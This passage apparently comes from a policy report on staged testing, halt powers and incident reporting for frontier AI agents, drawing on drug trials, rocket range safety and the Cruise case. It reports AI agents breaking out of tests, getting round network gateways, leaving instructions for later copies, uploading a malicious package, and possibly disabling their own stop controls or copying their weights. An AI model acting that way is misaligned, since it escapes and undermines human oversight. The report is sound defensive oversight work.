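When researchers first give a new drug to people, they start with a dose they expect to be very low, chosen using laboratory and animal studies. They give it to a small group of volunteers, a few of whom usually get a placebo instead. The researchers check symptoms, blood tests and the level of the drug in the body before giving a new group a higher dose. A regulator has to allow the trial to begin, and in the United States the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can stop it with a clinical hold.

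Such a trial has two kinds of interval, one between dose levels and one between volunteers who receive the same dose. Researchers gave the second much less attention until a trial in London in 2006.

### The TGN1412 trial

TGN1412 was an antibody that the German company TeGenero hoped would treat leukaemia and rheumatoid arthritis. It activated T cells, a type of white blood cell, by binding to a receptor called CD28. T cells normally need a second signal as well, but TGN1412 could activate them without it.

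The contract research company Parexel ran the trial in a unit at Northwick Park Hospital. The first group was to receive 0.1 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, and later groups 0.5, 2 and 5. Each group would have eight healthy men, six on the drug and two on a placebo. The first dose looked cautious because it was 500 times smaller than a dose that monkeys had tolerated.

On the morning of 13 March, staff began giving the first group their infusions, which took only a few minutes each and were spaced ten minutes apart. The six men on the drug each developed a headache between 50 and 90 minutes after their dose, and then symptoms such as back pain, nausea, fever and falling blood pressure. Their immune systems were releasing large amounts of signalling chemicals, a reaction called a cytokine storm. By the next day all six were critically ill in intensive care, with damage to several organs.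 Two needed intensive organ support, one for 8 days and the other for 16. All six survived, but one lost his toes and parts of his fingers. The two men on the placebo were unharmed.

The UK medicines regulator, the MHRA, looked for contamination, a manufacturing fault or a wrong dose, and found none. It concluded that the drug had most likely caused the reaction, through a biological effect in humans that the earlier studies had not predicted. Its inspectors found some shortcomings in how Parexel had run the trial, but judged that these had not caused the injuries. The staff had followed an approved dosing plan that was dangerous.

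The government also appointed a group of experts under Gordon Duff, a professor of medicine, which made 22 recommendations in its final report that December. The group wanted researchers to base the first dose on the smallest amount likely to have any biological effect in people, as well as on the amount animals could tolerate. It also recommended giving a new drug to one person at a time and observing each for a suitable period before dosing the next. Scientists later found that the T cells most likely to have caused the reaction lack CD28 in the monkey species TeGenero used, so a larger monkey study would probably not have revealed the danger either. When other researchers returned to the antibody years later, they started at about a thousandth of the London dose and saw no cytokine storm.

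The European Medicines Agency adopted guidance in 2007 that included both ideas. It revised the guidance in 2017, after a trial in Rennes, France, had shown that the interval between repeated doses matters too. On the evening of 10 January 2016, a volunteer who had been taking an experimental drug daily went to hospital. The next morning, staff gave another dose to the five other men in his dose group. The first man died a week later, and several of the others had neurological injuries. In the revised guidance, the agency gave more attention to repeated dosing, rules for stopping, and reviewing the data before raising the dose.

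### Leaving time for harm to appear

The interval between doses in London was too short. If harm takes *t* minutes to appear and staff treat a new person every *g* minutes, they will have treated about 1 + *t*/*g* people before the first one shows any sign of it. If harm appears after 60 minutes, that is about seven people with a 10-minute gap, but only one with a gap of a day. With the longer gap, the first man in London would have been harmed just as badly, but the other five would have been spared.

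For an AI test, *t* has to include the time it takes somebody to notice a failure. The UK AI Security Institute discovered its agents' behaviour three days after it began. In late July, Anthropic discovered an incident from April. If a developer added a new group of users every week and had the same delay as Anthropic, it would have added about a dozen more groups before it learned of the first failure.

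Better monitoring can detect harm sooner, but only after the harm has happened. Suppose the invented company's agent repairs a payroll program on 3 June and introduces an error in the month-end calculation. The program works normally until 30 June, when it pays everyone the wrong amount. A two-week stage would have ended with perfect results. Before setting the length of a stage, the company should therefore list the slowest credible ways for the agent to do harm, and the authority should ask what is missing from the list.

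A stage also has to give the harm a chance to happen. The observation period in a drug trial is useful because the drug is already in the volunteer's body. If the agent sat unused for a month before its next promotion, the company would learn almost nothing from that month.

### Stages for the software-maintenance agent

The table gives details of the five stages. As before, stages 3, 4 and 5 need a licence, so the authority has to agree to each. The numbers are illustrative, and an authority would set the actual ones based on the application.

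| Stage | Tools and network | Users and copies of the agent | What the company must show before the next stage | Who signs for the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sealed simulation | Copied software, no outside connection | No users; up to 200 copies | The seal passed its connection tests, and staff can explain every attempt to leave | Test director and safety officer, who notify the authority |
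| 2. Internal use | The company's own code and accounts, with logs | 5 staff and 5 copies, then 50 of each | Staff can undo any change within an hour, and a full month has passed, including month-end | Both officers, then the authority |
| 3. Filtered internet | 40 approved websites through a gateway | 1 copy, then 10, then 50; 1,000 runs in all | No contact outside the list, a stop within five minutes, and confirmation from site owners two weeks after the last run | Both officers, then the authority |
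| 4. Outside trial | Users' systems; suggestions only at first, installation later | 20 users, then 100, then 500 | Staff have traced every outage and data leak, and users have completed a month-end with the agent installing fixes | Both officers, then the authority |
| 5. General release | Any system a customer connects | New customers in batches | No worsening trend before each new batch | Both officers, within the limits of the licence |

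Stage 3 begins with a single copy of the agent, just as a drug trial should begin with a single volunteer. If the agent finds a way round the gateway, 50 copies could all use it before anyone reads a log. The smaller steps within a stage don't each need the authority's approval, but the licence should state how long each must last.

In Stage 4, the agent can only suggest fixes at first, so that the company doesn't change too much at once. If the company gave 500 strangers an agent that could install its own fixes and something broke, its engineers would struggle to tell whether the new users, the new permission or the number of copies was responsible. Flight-test teams similarly try not to explore a new speed and a new load together.

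Both company officers can be under pressure to sign, and two recommendations from Stix and colleagues could help them. The first is that a company test a model for scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of goals its developer doesn't share, before using it internally. The second is that a dedicated board supervise decisions about internal deployment. These recommendations are for companies, so such a board would strengthen the signatures at the first two stages but couldn't replace the authority's signature at the later ones.

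### When a retrained model has to start again

If the company retrains the agent during stage 4, its evidence about the agent's behaviour is out of date, because that evidence describes a model the company is no longer testing. Its results for the gateway and the backups still hold, because retraining the agent doesn't change the network. The safest rule would send any retrained model back to stage 1, but let the company reuse its network results and shorten the early stages if the new version behaves much as the old one did in them.

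A rule like this only works if everybody knows which model it applies to. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests that the developer file a hash of each checkpoint with an auditor. A checkpoint is a version of a model saved during training, and its hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the weights change at all. Nobody could use the checkpoint internally, except for safety testing, until a set number of days after the filing. The delay would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, partly because some problems of more capable models, such as those that arise over long tasks or among many agents, take longer to find.

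Training could continue during the wait. annawang decided against blocking it because that would give developers a reason to submit fewer checkpoints for testing. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named checkpoint early to deal with a specific incident, for example to use a patched model against one that was already doing damage.

Under this proposal, the wait applies to a family of models once one of its checkpoints is substantially more capable than the last model to complete a wait. This keeps minor updates from slowing the process, but it would miss changes that make an agent less safe without making it more capable. Removing a model's safety training can be cheap, as the Centre for Future Generations pointed out, and may not change its scores on capability tests. In a staged test, a model should also return to an earlier stage when its safety training or filters change.

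### How many clean runs are enough

Companies will want to move on to the next stage after a certain number of runs without a failure. If *n* independent runs produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three.

To see why, suppose each run fails with probability *p*. The chance that one run goes well is 1 − *p*, so the chance that all *n* go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would still turn up 5% of the time:

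(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*. So *np* ≈ 3, and *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

A company therefore needs about 30,000 clean runs to show that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. The 1,000 runs of stage 3 would only show that the rate is below 3 in 1,000. At the rate of break-ins in Anthropic's July review, about 1 in 23,500, 1,000 runs would have a 96% chance of including no break-in.

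Even after 30,000 clean runs, an agent could still fail often once many customers use it. If the true failure rate were 1 in 10,000, a million customer runs would produce about 100 failures. If 10,000 customers each used the agent once every working day, that would be about one failure a day for 100 working days. That may be acceptable if a failure means a clumsy fix that someone reverses in an hour, but not if it means a break-in at a hospital.

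The rule also assumes that the runs are independent, and runs of an agent usually are not. All the copies have the same weights and often the same instructions, so a situation that misleads one will probably mislead the others. They may also use the same network. Suppose the company spreads 30,000 runs evenly across 30 test environments. If the danger is a badly configured environment, the company has examined only 30 cases, and a clean record shows only that fewer than about 10% of such environments have the fault. Agents can also influence each other, as when later agents in the institute's July tests found and used instructions that an earlier one had left behind.

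Repeated attempts can also let a company pass without lowering the failure rate. Suppose the true rate is 1 in 10,000, and after each failure the company makes a change that does nothing and restarts the count. It will still reach 30,000 consecutive clean runs after about 190,000 runs on average. A large developer could plausibly do that many, since Anthropic's review covered 141,006. The company should therefore have to report every attempt, including abandoned ones, and explain why its last change should have lowered the rate.

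An authority should still ask for the number of failures, since a stage with several failures in its first hundred runs isn't ready to end. But a count of zero doesn't by itself justify moving to a much more exposed stage. The company would also need tests in more varied environments, attempts by outside experts to provoke a failure, and containment that still works if the estimate is wrong.

### Waiting before a model helps to build the next one

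A frontier developer can use a new model to help build its successor, which is more consequential than using it to maintain software. If the successor is better at AI research, it can speed up work on the next model, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Each cycle could leave people less time to find out what the current model does.

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a waiting period before a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities could be used to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. The wait would last perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could make it substantially longer. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes the proposal at length. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) offers five principles for legislation. The wait would serve the one that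 sets a speed limit against full self-improvement, in which models build their successors with no human intervention or understanding. Under the other four, companies would assess their own risks, submit to outside tests and audits, give evaluators a place inside the company, and advance the most capable models at a controlled pace.

Amodei rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable because he believes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. Anthropic has adopted a shorter, 14-day wait as an experiment and may lengthen it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*. The company has also delayed the first phase of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and says it used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues.

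The most common objection is that the wait is too short. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, called the proposed waiting periods "too fast" and said the industry could still get dangerously close to full self-improvement, Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported. Two analyses estimate how much time the waits would buy:

| Wait | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
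|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months, for a wait of 60 to 90 days | About 3.5 to 5 months, for a wait of 60 to 90 days | 126 days |

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, explain that the delays are small because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. They note that Amodei had earlier hoped for an extra year or two. Their result doesn't independently confirm Lifland's, since both come from modelling by the AI Futures Project, where Lifland works. Lifland describes his figures as medians with high uncertainty, and he generously assumed that the 60-to-90-day wait would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement in a model.

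The 14-day version has attracted the harshest criticism. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) assumes, for the sake of argument, six more generations of Claude once self-improvement takes off. Six 14-day waits would then delay progress by only 84 days, even if all research stopped during each one. Lifland is less critical and thinks the experiment has some value as practice.

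These critics judge the wait by how much it slows AI development. As a stage in a test, its purpose is to give problems time to appear before the model affects its successor. Two weeks would have been long enough to notice the behaviour in the institute's July tests, but far too short for Anthropic's April incident. How well the wait works also depends on what the developer does with the model in the meantime. Amodei's proposal restricts only one use of the model, so the developer could give it other internal work. Under annawang's version, the developer could use the model internally only for safety testing. This would suit a staged test better because the model would have less access while its testers were still learning about it.

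A 90-day wait also needs a rule for what happens when it ends. Amodei has also suggested checkpoints, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI*. Here, a checkpoint is a capability threshold at which a model would need evidence of specific safety properties before it could advance or be deployed. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project doubt that this can work. According to Common Dreams, they argue that nobody knows how to reliably determine a model's future dangers, so case-by-case approval could let companies carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval". Lifland would rather cap the computing power companies use for AI research. He still wants the government to be able to block internal training and deployment, because he trusts companies even less to weigh the risks of their own work.

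Their argument is serious for any staged test, since an official who signs at a hold point may know little more than the developer. It is strongest where approval depends on predicting what a new model will do, and weaker where the authority can check something directly, such as whether the gateway blocks traffic or staff can stop the agent in five minutes. Approving a model that helps to build its successor depends mostly on prediction, because a gateway can't show whether the model has put a subtle flaw into the next one's training.

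Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, agrees with many of Amodei's proposals but doubts that Anthropic will support them in practice. According to Common Dreams, he said on social media that the only federal bill the company had backed would restrict the government's power to block dangerous models. That is a reason to write the waiting period into a licence, so the developer can't shorten it when a competitor gets ahead.

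## Halting a test

The team running a staged test can stop it, an independent monitor can call for a stop, or an authority can order one. The team can act within seconds but has the most to lose from stopping. An authority has no stake in the result, but it may hear of a failure only days later, and it gets most of its facts from the developer. A licence should therefore provide for all three.

### Stopping a rocket in flight

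Before a launch, engineers calculate how far the rocket can stray before its debris could hit people, and use the result to set limits on its position and speed. At a traditional launch site, a safety officer tracks the rocket and, if it crosses a limit, sends a radio command to destroy it or shut down its engines. On many newer rockets, an onboard computer checks the limits and ends the flight automatically if the rocket crosses one.

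Engineers and safety staff decide before a launch, when nobody is under pressure to save the mission, whether the satellite on board is worth the risk. The range safety officer doesn't have to revisit that decision during the flight or find out why the rocket is off course. When the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, its two boosters flew on alone, and the officer destroyed them 37 seconds later.

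The limits also allow for delay. If a rocket travels at 2 kilometres per second and the command takes three seconds to work, the officer has to send it at least 6 kilometres before the point where the flight must end. The invented company faces the same problem in stage 3, where staff have five minutes to stop every run. An agent that sends ten requests a second can send 3,000 in that time. The gateway should therefore cut the connection automatically the first time an agent contacts anything outside the approved list, and the person on duty should then decide what happens next.

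For the most dangerous flights, the FAA requires the abort system to have a design reliability of 99.9%, with 95% confidence. By the rule of three, a launch company would need about 3,000 successful trials in a row to show this by testing alone, so it relies heavily on analysis, component tests and duplicate equipment. An AI developer can easily rehearse a stop thousands of times. It should vary the conditions, because a stop that works 3,000 times on an idle network may still fail on a busy one.

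### Independent monitors in drug trials

In many large drug trials, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting the drug. This prevents bias, but the doctors also can't tell whether the drug is killing their patients. A data monitoring committee of outside doctors and statisticians reviews the results for each group at intervals and recommends whether the company should continue, change or stop the trial.

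In December 2006, such a committee was monitoring Pfizer's trial of torcetrapib, a heart drug, in about 15,000 patients. It found 82 deaths among patients taking torcetrapib with an older drug, against 51 among those taking the older drug alone. The committee recommended stopping the trial, and Pfizer ended it the same day.

Committees usually agree in advance how much evidence would justify stopping, and they often require less for harm than for benefit. They decide in advance because checking the data repeatedly makes false alarms more likely. If a committee looks five times and applies the usual 5% significance threshold each time, a drug with no effect has about a 14% chance of appearing to have one. Someone monitoring an AI test who checks the number of blocked connections every day will also eventually see an alarming jump by chance, so the threshold needs to account for the number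 of checks.

These committees can only advise, although a company that ignored one would risk its reputation and probably its trial. An AI licence could make the monitor's decision to halt a test binding until the authority has reviewed it. The monitor would need live access to the logs and should not report to the test director. A drug committee may meet only every few months, which would be far too slow for AI agents that can cause harm within hours.

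### The FDA's clinical hold

A company that wants to test a new drug on people in the United States sends its plans to the FDA and may begin after 30 days unless the agency objects. The FDA can object with a clinical hold, an order that delays a trial or suspends one already running.

The FDA can impose a hold if the trial would expose volunteers to an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury, or if the company hasn't supplied enough information to assess the risks. It can also impose one if the researchers are unqualified or their briefing document is misleading or seriously incomplete. It can put a later trial on hold if the design clearly can't answer the trial's question.

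Insufficient information would be an especially useful ground for halting AI tests. When a company leaves out the data needed to judge whether a drug is dangerous, the FDA can halt the trial without proving that it is. An AI authority with the same power could stop a test because the developer couldn't explain an outgoing connection, without first establishing what the agent had done with it.

The FDA normally tries to resolve the problem with the company before imposing a hold, unless volunteers face immediate and serious risk. It can give the order by telephone, but must send a written explanation within 30 days. Once the company has answered every point, the FDA has 30 days to reply. The company can't resume the trial until the agency agrees, whereas a new trial can begin if the agency doesn't respond.

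A partial hold stops only part of the work. The FDA might let patients already in a trial continue while barring new ones, or allow doses only up to a certain level. A company that disagrees can ask for reconsideration and appeal to more senior officials, but the hold stays in place meanwhile. An AI authority could use a partial hold to let the invented company keep testing its agent on copied software while the authority investigated a problem with the internet gateway.

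### What happened to Cruise

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The driverless car braked but hit her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact and moved the car towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it. She survived with serious injuries.

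Cruise staff met officials from several agencies the next day, including California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which had issued the company's driverless permits, and the federal road safety agency, NHTSA. The staff played a video of the crash but did not mention the dragging, which more than 100 employees already knew about. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, later found that the staff had intended officials to learn of the dragging from the video, and that a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing all of it clearly. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written reports to NHTSA.

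The DMV said it had learned of the dragging from another agency and received the full video only on 13 October. Cruise disputed this and said it had shown the full video on 3 October. On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and commercial driverless service, with immediate effect and no end date. Its reasons were that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The halt was partial because Cruise could still test cars with a human safety driver.

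Cruise's driverless cars had stayed on the road for the 22 days between the crash and the suspension, running the same software as the car that dragged the woman. Cruise then stopped its driverless cars nationwide and recalled 950 of them to change the software. Its chief executive resigned in November, and the company cut about a quarter of its staff in December.

In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay $112,500 to California's utilities commission and $1.5 million to NHTSA. It also admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. That December, General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business, in which it had invested more than $10 billion, citing the cost of expanding and growing competition. The suspension was probably not the only reason, but losing the permits and the regulators' trust clearly hurt Cruise far more than the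 fines did.

On 3 October the DMV had all the legal power it needed but lacked a clear account of the crash. An AI authority would be in an even weaker position, because an agent's break-in, unlike a car crash, may have no witnesses. The authority should therefore get the original logs directly, with a copy that the developer can't alter. It should also be able to suspend a licence because the developer misled it, even if the test later turns out to have been safe.

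### The order that took two AI models offline

The US government has already halted access to AI models once, using export law. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the letter that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent to Anthropic on 12 June. The letter required Anthropic to get an export licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic said it couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone.

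The letter reportedly followed a warning from another US company that researchers had bypassed the models' safeguards and could use the models to find and exploit unknown software flaws. Anthropic considered the weaknesses minor and common to other models, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). The government did not publish the order or its reasons at the time, so outsiders could not judge who was right.

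On 26 June, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5. Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026) records that Commerce ended the directive on 30 June. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that Anthropic restored access the next day.

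The legal basis was doubtful. Mayer Brown notes that the Commerce Department had advised companies for years that remote access to software in the cloud was not an export. One of the two provisions the department cited concerns diversion to military intelligence in particular countries, including China and Russia, yet the order covered foreign persons everywhere. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. The Institute for Law & AI criticised the government for improvising with powers not designed for frontier AI and for giving the company no due process. It called for legislation even if the decision was justified.

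### Powers to halt AI, in force and proposed

Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to require the provider of a general-purpose model to comply with the AI Act, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But withdrawal and recall apply to products already on the market, so the power is of little use for halting a sealed test of an unreleased model. National authorities can suspend or end the real-world trials of high-risk systems that they approve under Article 60, but few frontier tests fall under that article.

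The table compares these powers with the main American ones. "Unclear" marks points that published summaries of a proposal leave open.

| Power | Trigger | Who decides | Standard of proof | Duration | Appeal | Reaches an unreleased model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission (in force) | Breach of the Act, or a systemic risk | The Commission | "Serious and substantiated concern" for measures to reduce a risk | No fixed limit | EU courts | Rarely |
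| US export controls (used in June 2026) | National security, including diversion to foreign military intelligence | Commerce Department | "Unacceptable risk" of diversion | Until withdrawn | Federal court | Possibly, if foreign staff have access |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | A covered incident outside structured testing | Homeland Security Secretary | A determination that the incident has occurred | No fixed limit | Petition within 48 hours; federal appeals court within 60 days | No |
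| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce Secretary | Preliminary determination, then a written finding | 45 days, then 90 days, renewable | Hearing, then federal court | Yes |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Unacceptable danger | Commerce Secretary | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Probably, since testing starts before internal use |
| MONITOR Act | A dangerous model | Presumably a new regulator in Commerce | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
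| Anthropic's draft bill | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI companies to maintain the ability to shut down their systems. After a covered incident, the Homeland Security Secretary could order a response in proportion to the danger, up to a complete shutdown. A covered incident could be a system sabotaging an instruction to shut it down or hiding its actions from a monitor, even if this causes no damage. Breaking the Act's ordinary rules could cost a company up to $2 million a day, and defying an order up to $20 million a day.

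A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider the order, but would have to obey it in the meantime. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the petition would count as refused. The order would have no expiry date, so a company that lost its petition would have to keep obeying unless the appeals court overturned the order or the Secretary withdrew it.

The bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and it covers only systems that a company offers to others. Broadband Breakfast points out that the Hugging Face break-in began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released. A lawyer might argue that a test stops being structured when the agent escapes, especially since the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, but that argument would not bring an unreleased model under the bill. The exclusion makes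 sense for a sealed exercise in which testers try to provoke an agent into resisting shutdown, because their success shouldn't trigger a federal order, but it should end when the agent reaches an outside system.

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would apply to development and internal use as well as release. The Commerce Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination. The Secretary would normally have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but an urgent danger could justify acting immediately. A final order would need a written finding with reasons. Each order would have to state the conditions for ending it, and would also bind anyone who knowingly helped the developer to break it, which could include a contractor running the test environment. Penalties would be up to $10 million a day, and up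 to ten years in prison for wilful violations.

A developer could request a hearing within ten days, at which the Secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supported the order. But the decision could take 30 days and the order could continue for a week after that, so a developer that requested a hearing on the first day might still wait 37 days. No court could review the order before it became final, except on constitutional claims. The June suspension lasted 18 days, and an equally questionable order under this bill could last twice as long before a court reviewed it. A shorter provisional period or early court review would fix this without slowing the first response.

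FRONTIER would also make its procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would seem to rule out another order like the one in June. The government could still cite another reason for acting, such as keeping a technology away from foreign spies.

The bill's threshold for government action is a larger problem for tests. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* notes that developers would have to report several kinds of incident that caused no harm, while the government could act only on large events. A developer whose agents broke into one small company after another might never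 meet the threshold.

Anthropic's draft bill uses almost the same threshold but requires a judge to act first. If an outside evaluator found an imminent risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that all other federal agencies would lose the power to suspend a model. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* adds that this limit on other agencies would also cover development and internal use.

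Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than FRONTIER, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*. Anthropic has an obvious interest in limiting a power the government had just used against it. The June order shows why a company might want a judge involved, and judges can act within hours in an emergency. But officials would first have to turn incomplete technical evidence into a court application while the agent kept running. It would be safer to let officials stop a test in progress for a few days on their own authority and require a judge's approval for a longer halt.

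The other proposals are less settled. The SAFE AI draft includes emergency halting powers, but the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026) describes a separate Senate bill with the same short name as dealing mainly with abusive AI-generated images. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar are negotiating a bill that would let the government block unsafe releases and let companies challenge the decision in federal court. As of September, the senators had not published a text or settled how much power the government would have (Stan, 2026, *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports*).

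The pause in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would apply whether or not officials found a danger in each case. It would avoid arguments about whether a particular test was dangerous enough to stop, but would also stop many safe tests. Companies that violated the Act's ban on superintelligence could lose their charters and have to surrender their technology for destruction, and executives could face up to 20 years in prison, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026).

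A test licence would let the authority act without meeting these high thresholds. Instead of having to predict 50 deaths, it could suspend the licence because the agent had contacted an unapproved website, staff had missed the five-minute limit, or the company had withheld a log. These facts are much easier to prove than an imminent catastrophe, and the company would have accepted the conditions before the test started.

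### When stopping is worth the cost

A simple rule is to stop when the expected loss from continuing is greater than the cost of the delay:

stop if *p* × *L* > *C*

Here *p* is the probability of the harm, *L* is the loss that stopping would prevent, and *C* is the cost of the delay. Dividing both sides by *L* gives *C* ÷ *L*, the probability at which stopping becomes worthwhile.

Suppose an alarm suggests that the invented company's agent has found a way around the gateway. Halting the test for four days would cost $100,000. If the agent has escaped, it will do $2 million of damage to other companies' systems. The loss that counts depends on how much of that damage can be undone.

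| If the agent has escaped | Lasting loss | Stop if the probability is above |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers can undo 90% of the damage | $200,000 | 50% |
| Nobody can undo any of the damage | $2 million | 5% |
| The agent copies its own weights to the internet | $50 million | 0.2% |

The first two rows have the same damage and the same cost of stopping, so irreversibility alone lowers the evidence needed from 50% to 5%.

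The company then has to work out whether the agent really got around the gateway. Suppose the agent does so on one day in 1,000, and the alarm sounds on 90% of those days and on 1% of ordinary days. In 100,000 days of testing, the alarm would sound on 90 of the 100 days with an escape and on 999 of the 99,900 ordinary days. Only 90 of the 1,089 alarms, or about 8%, would be real.

A four-day halt is therefore justified if nobody can undo the damage, but not if engineers can undo 90% of it. Even when the halt is justified, about eleven alarms in twelve will be false, so stopping a safe test doesn't prove that the regulator made a bad decision.

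A shorter stop needs less evidence. Stopping for one hour would cost about $1,000, so even in the first row of the table it would be worthwhile if the chance of a real escape were above 0.5%, provided staff can use the hour to find out whether the escape is real. Automatic stops should therefore be brief and easy to trigger, while an order that lasts for weeks should need better evidence.

The developer may decide differently, because it pays for the delay while outsiders suffer most of the damage. If it expects to pay only a tenth of the $2 million, it will treat the loss as $200,000 and wait to halt the test until it is more than 50% sure. Full liability would reduce this bias, as long as the developer could pay and the victims could prove what happened.

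These figures are guesses, as are all estimates of an AI test's risk, but they only need to be precise enough to show whether the company should stop the test. If the agent may be copying its weights, the company should stop even if its 8% estimate is 40 times too high. The decision in the second row is close, because the company should not stop if its estimate is even twice too high. The cost of delay can also include harm to other people, for example if the test was about to reveal a flaw in a model that customers already use.

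### How a halt can fail or do harm

A stop command may not work. When SpaceX first launched its complete Starship rocket in April 2023, the rocket lost control and the onboard safety system fired its explosive charges, but the rocket took about 40 seconds after that to break up. An AI developer can make a similar mistake if its stop button ends the agent's main program but not the other programs the agent has started. The stop controls should also run on equipment the agent can't reach, since an agent that can edit its own stop command may disable it.

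An automatic stop can also do harm when the system wrongly classifies its situation. Cruise's car had already stopped when it began the manoeuvre that dragged the woman, which was meant to make the car safer after a crash. A company that cuts off its agent halfway through a software update may leave a customer's payroll system unusable. The company should decide beforehand whether the agent finishes its current step, reverses it or freezes, and should test each option. Freezing the machines instead of wiping them also preserves evidence for investigators.

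An agent's actions may continue to have effects outside the test after every copy of it has stopped, as could happen with the malicious package that one of Anthropic's models uploaded. A halt order should therefore require the company to cancel passwords and access keys, close rented cloud machines and warn anyone who may have received the agent's files. FRONTIER's orders would normally extend to modified versions of a halted model and to later models trained largely on its outputs. This would prevent a developer from carrying on under a new name, but it would not stop a thief who already had a copy.

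Interrupting a released system can hurt people who had no part in the failure. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises this concern about companies that depend on a model for daily work. In June, organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure were the first to regain access to Mythos 5, after two weeks without it. If Anthropic was right that other models had the same weaknesses, attackers could have switched to one of those while the defenders waited. The Kill Switch Act asks officials to consider slowing the service, blocking a single capability or returning to an earlier version before a full shutdown. Customers rarely depend on internal tests, so an authority can usually stop a test sooner than a released product.

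Too many false alarms are also dangerous, because staff learn to ignore them. If the invented company's alarm sounds on 1% of days, one team will hear it three or four times a year and should take it seriously. With 200 such tests running, staff in a shared control room would hear about two false alarms every day. The company could require a second, independent signal before a long halt, but the first signal should still trigger a brief automatic stop.

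## Reporting incidents and near misses

An authority can halt a test only if it knows that something has gone wrong, and it usually finds out from the developer. A reporting duty specifies which events the developer must report, how soon, to whom and in what detail. It should also specify what happens to a developer that reports its own mistake. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes reporting, a formal notice to a designated authority, from the continuous exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers and governments. Frontier AI needs both, because the authority wants to hear about a break-in the same day, while other developers mainly want to know whether they have the same fault.

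### Reporting in aviation, drug trials and driverless cars

In the United States, an aircraft operator must notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent body that investigates crashes, immediately after an accident, which means a death, a serious injury or substantial damage to the aircraft. The operator must also immediately report certain serious incidents, such as a fire in flight or a failure of the flight controls, even if nobody was hurt. After an accident, the operator has ten days to file a written report, so the first notice can be short.

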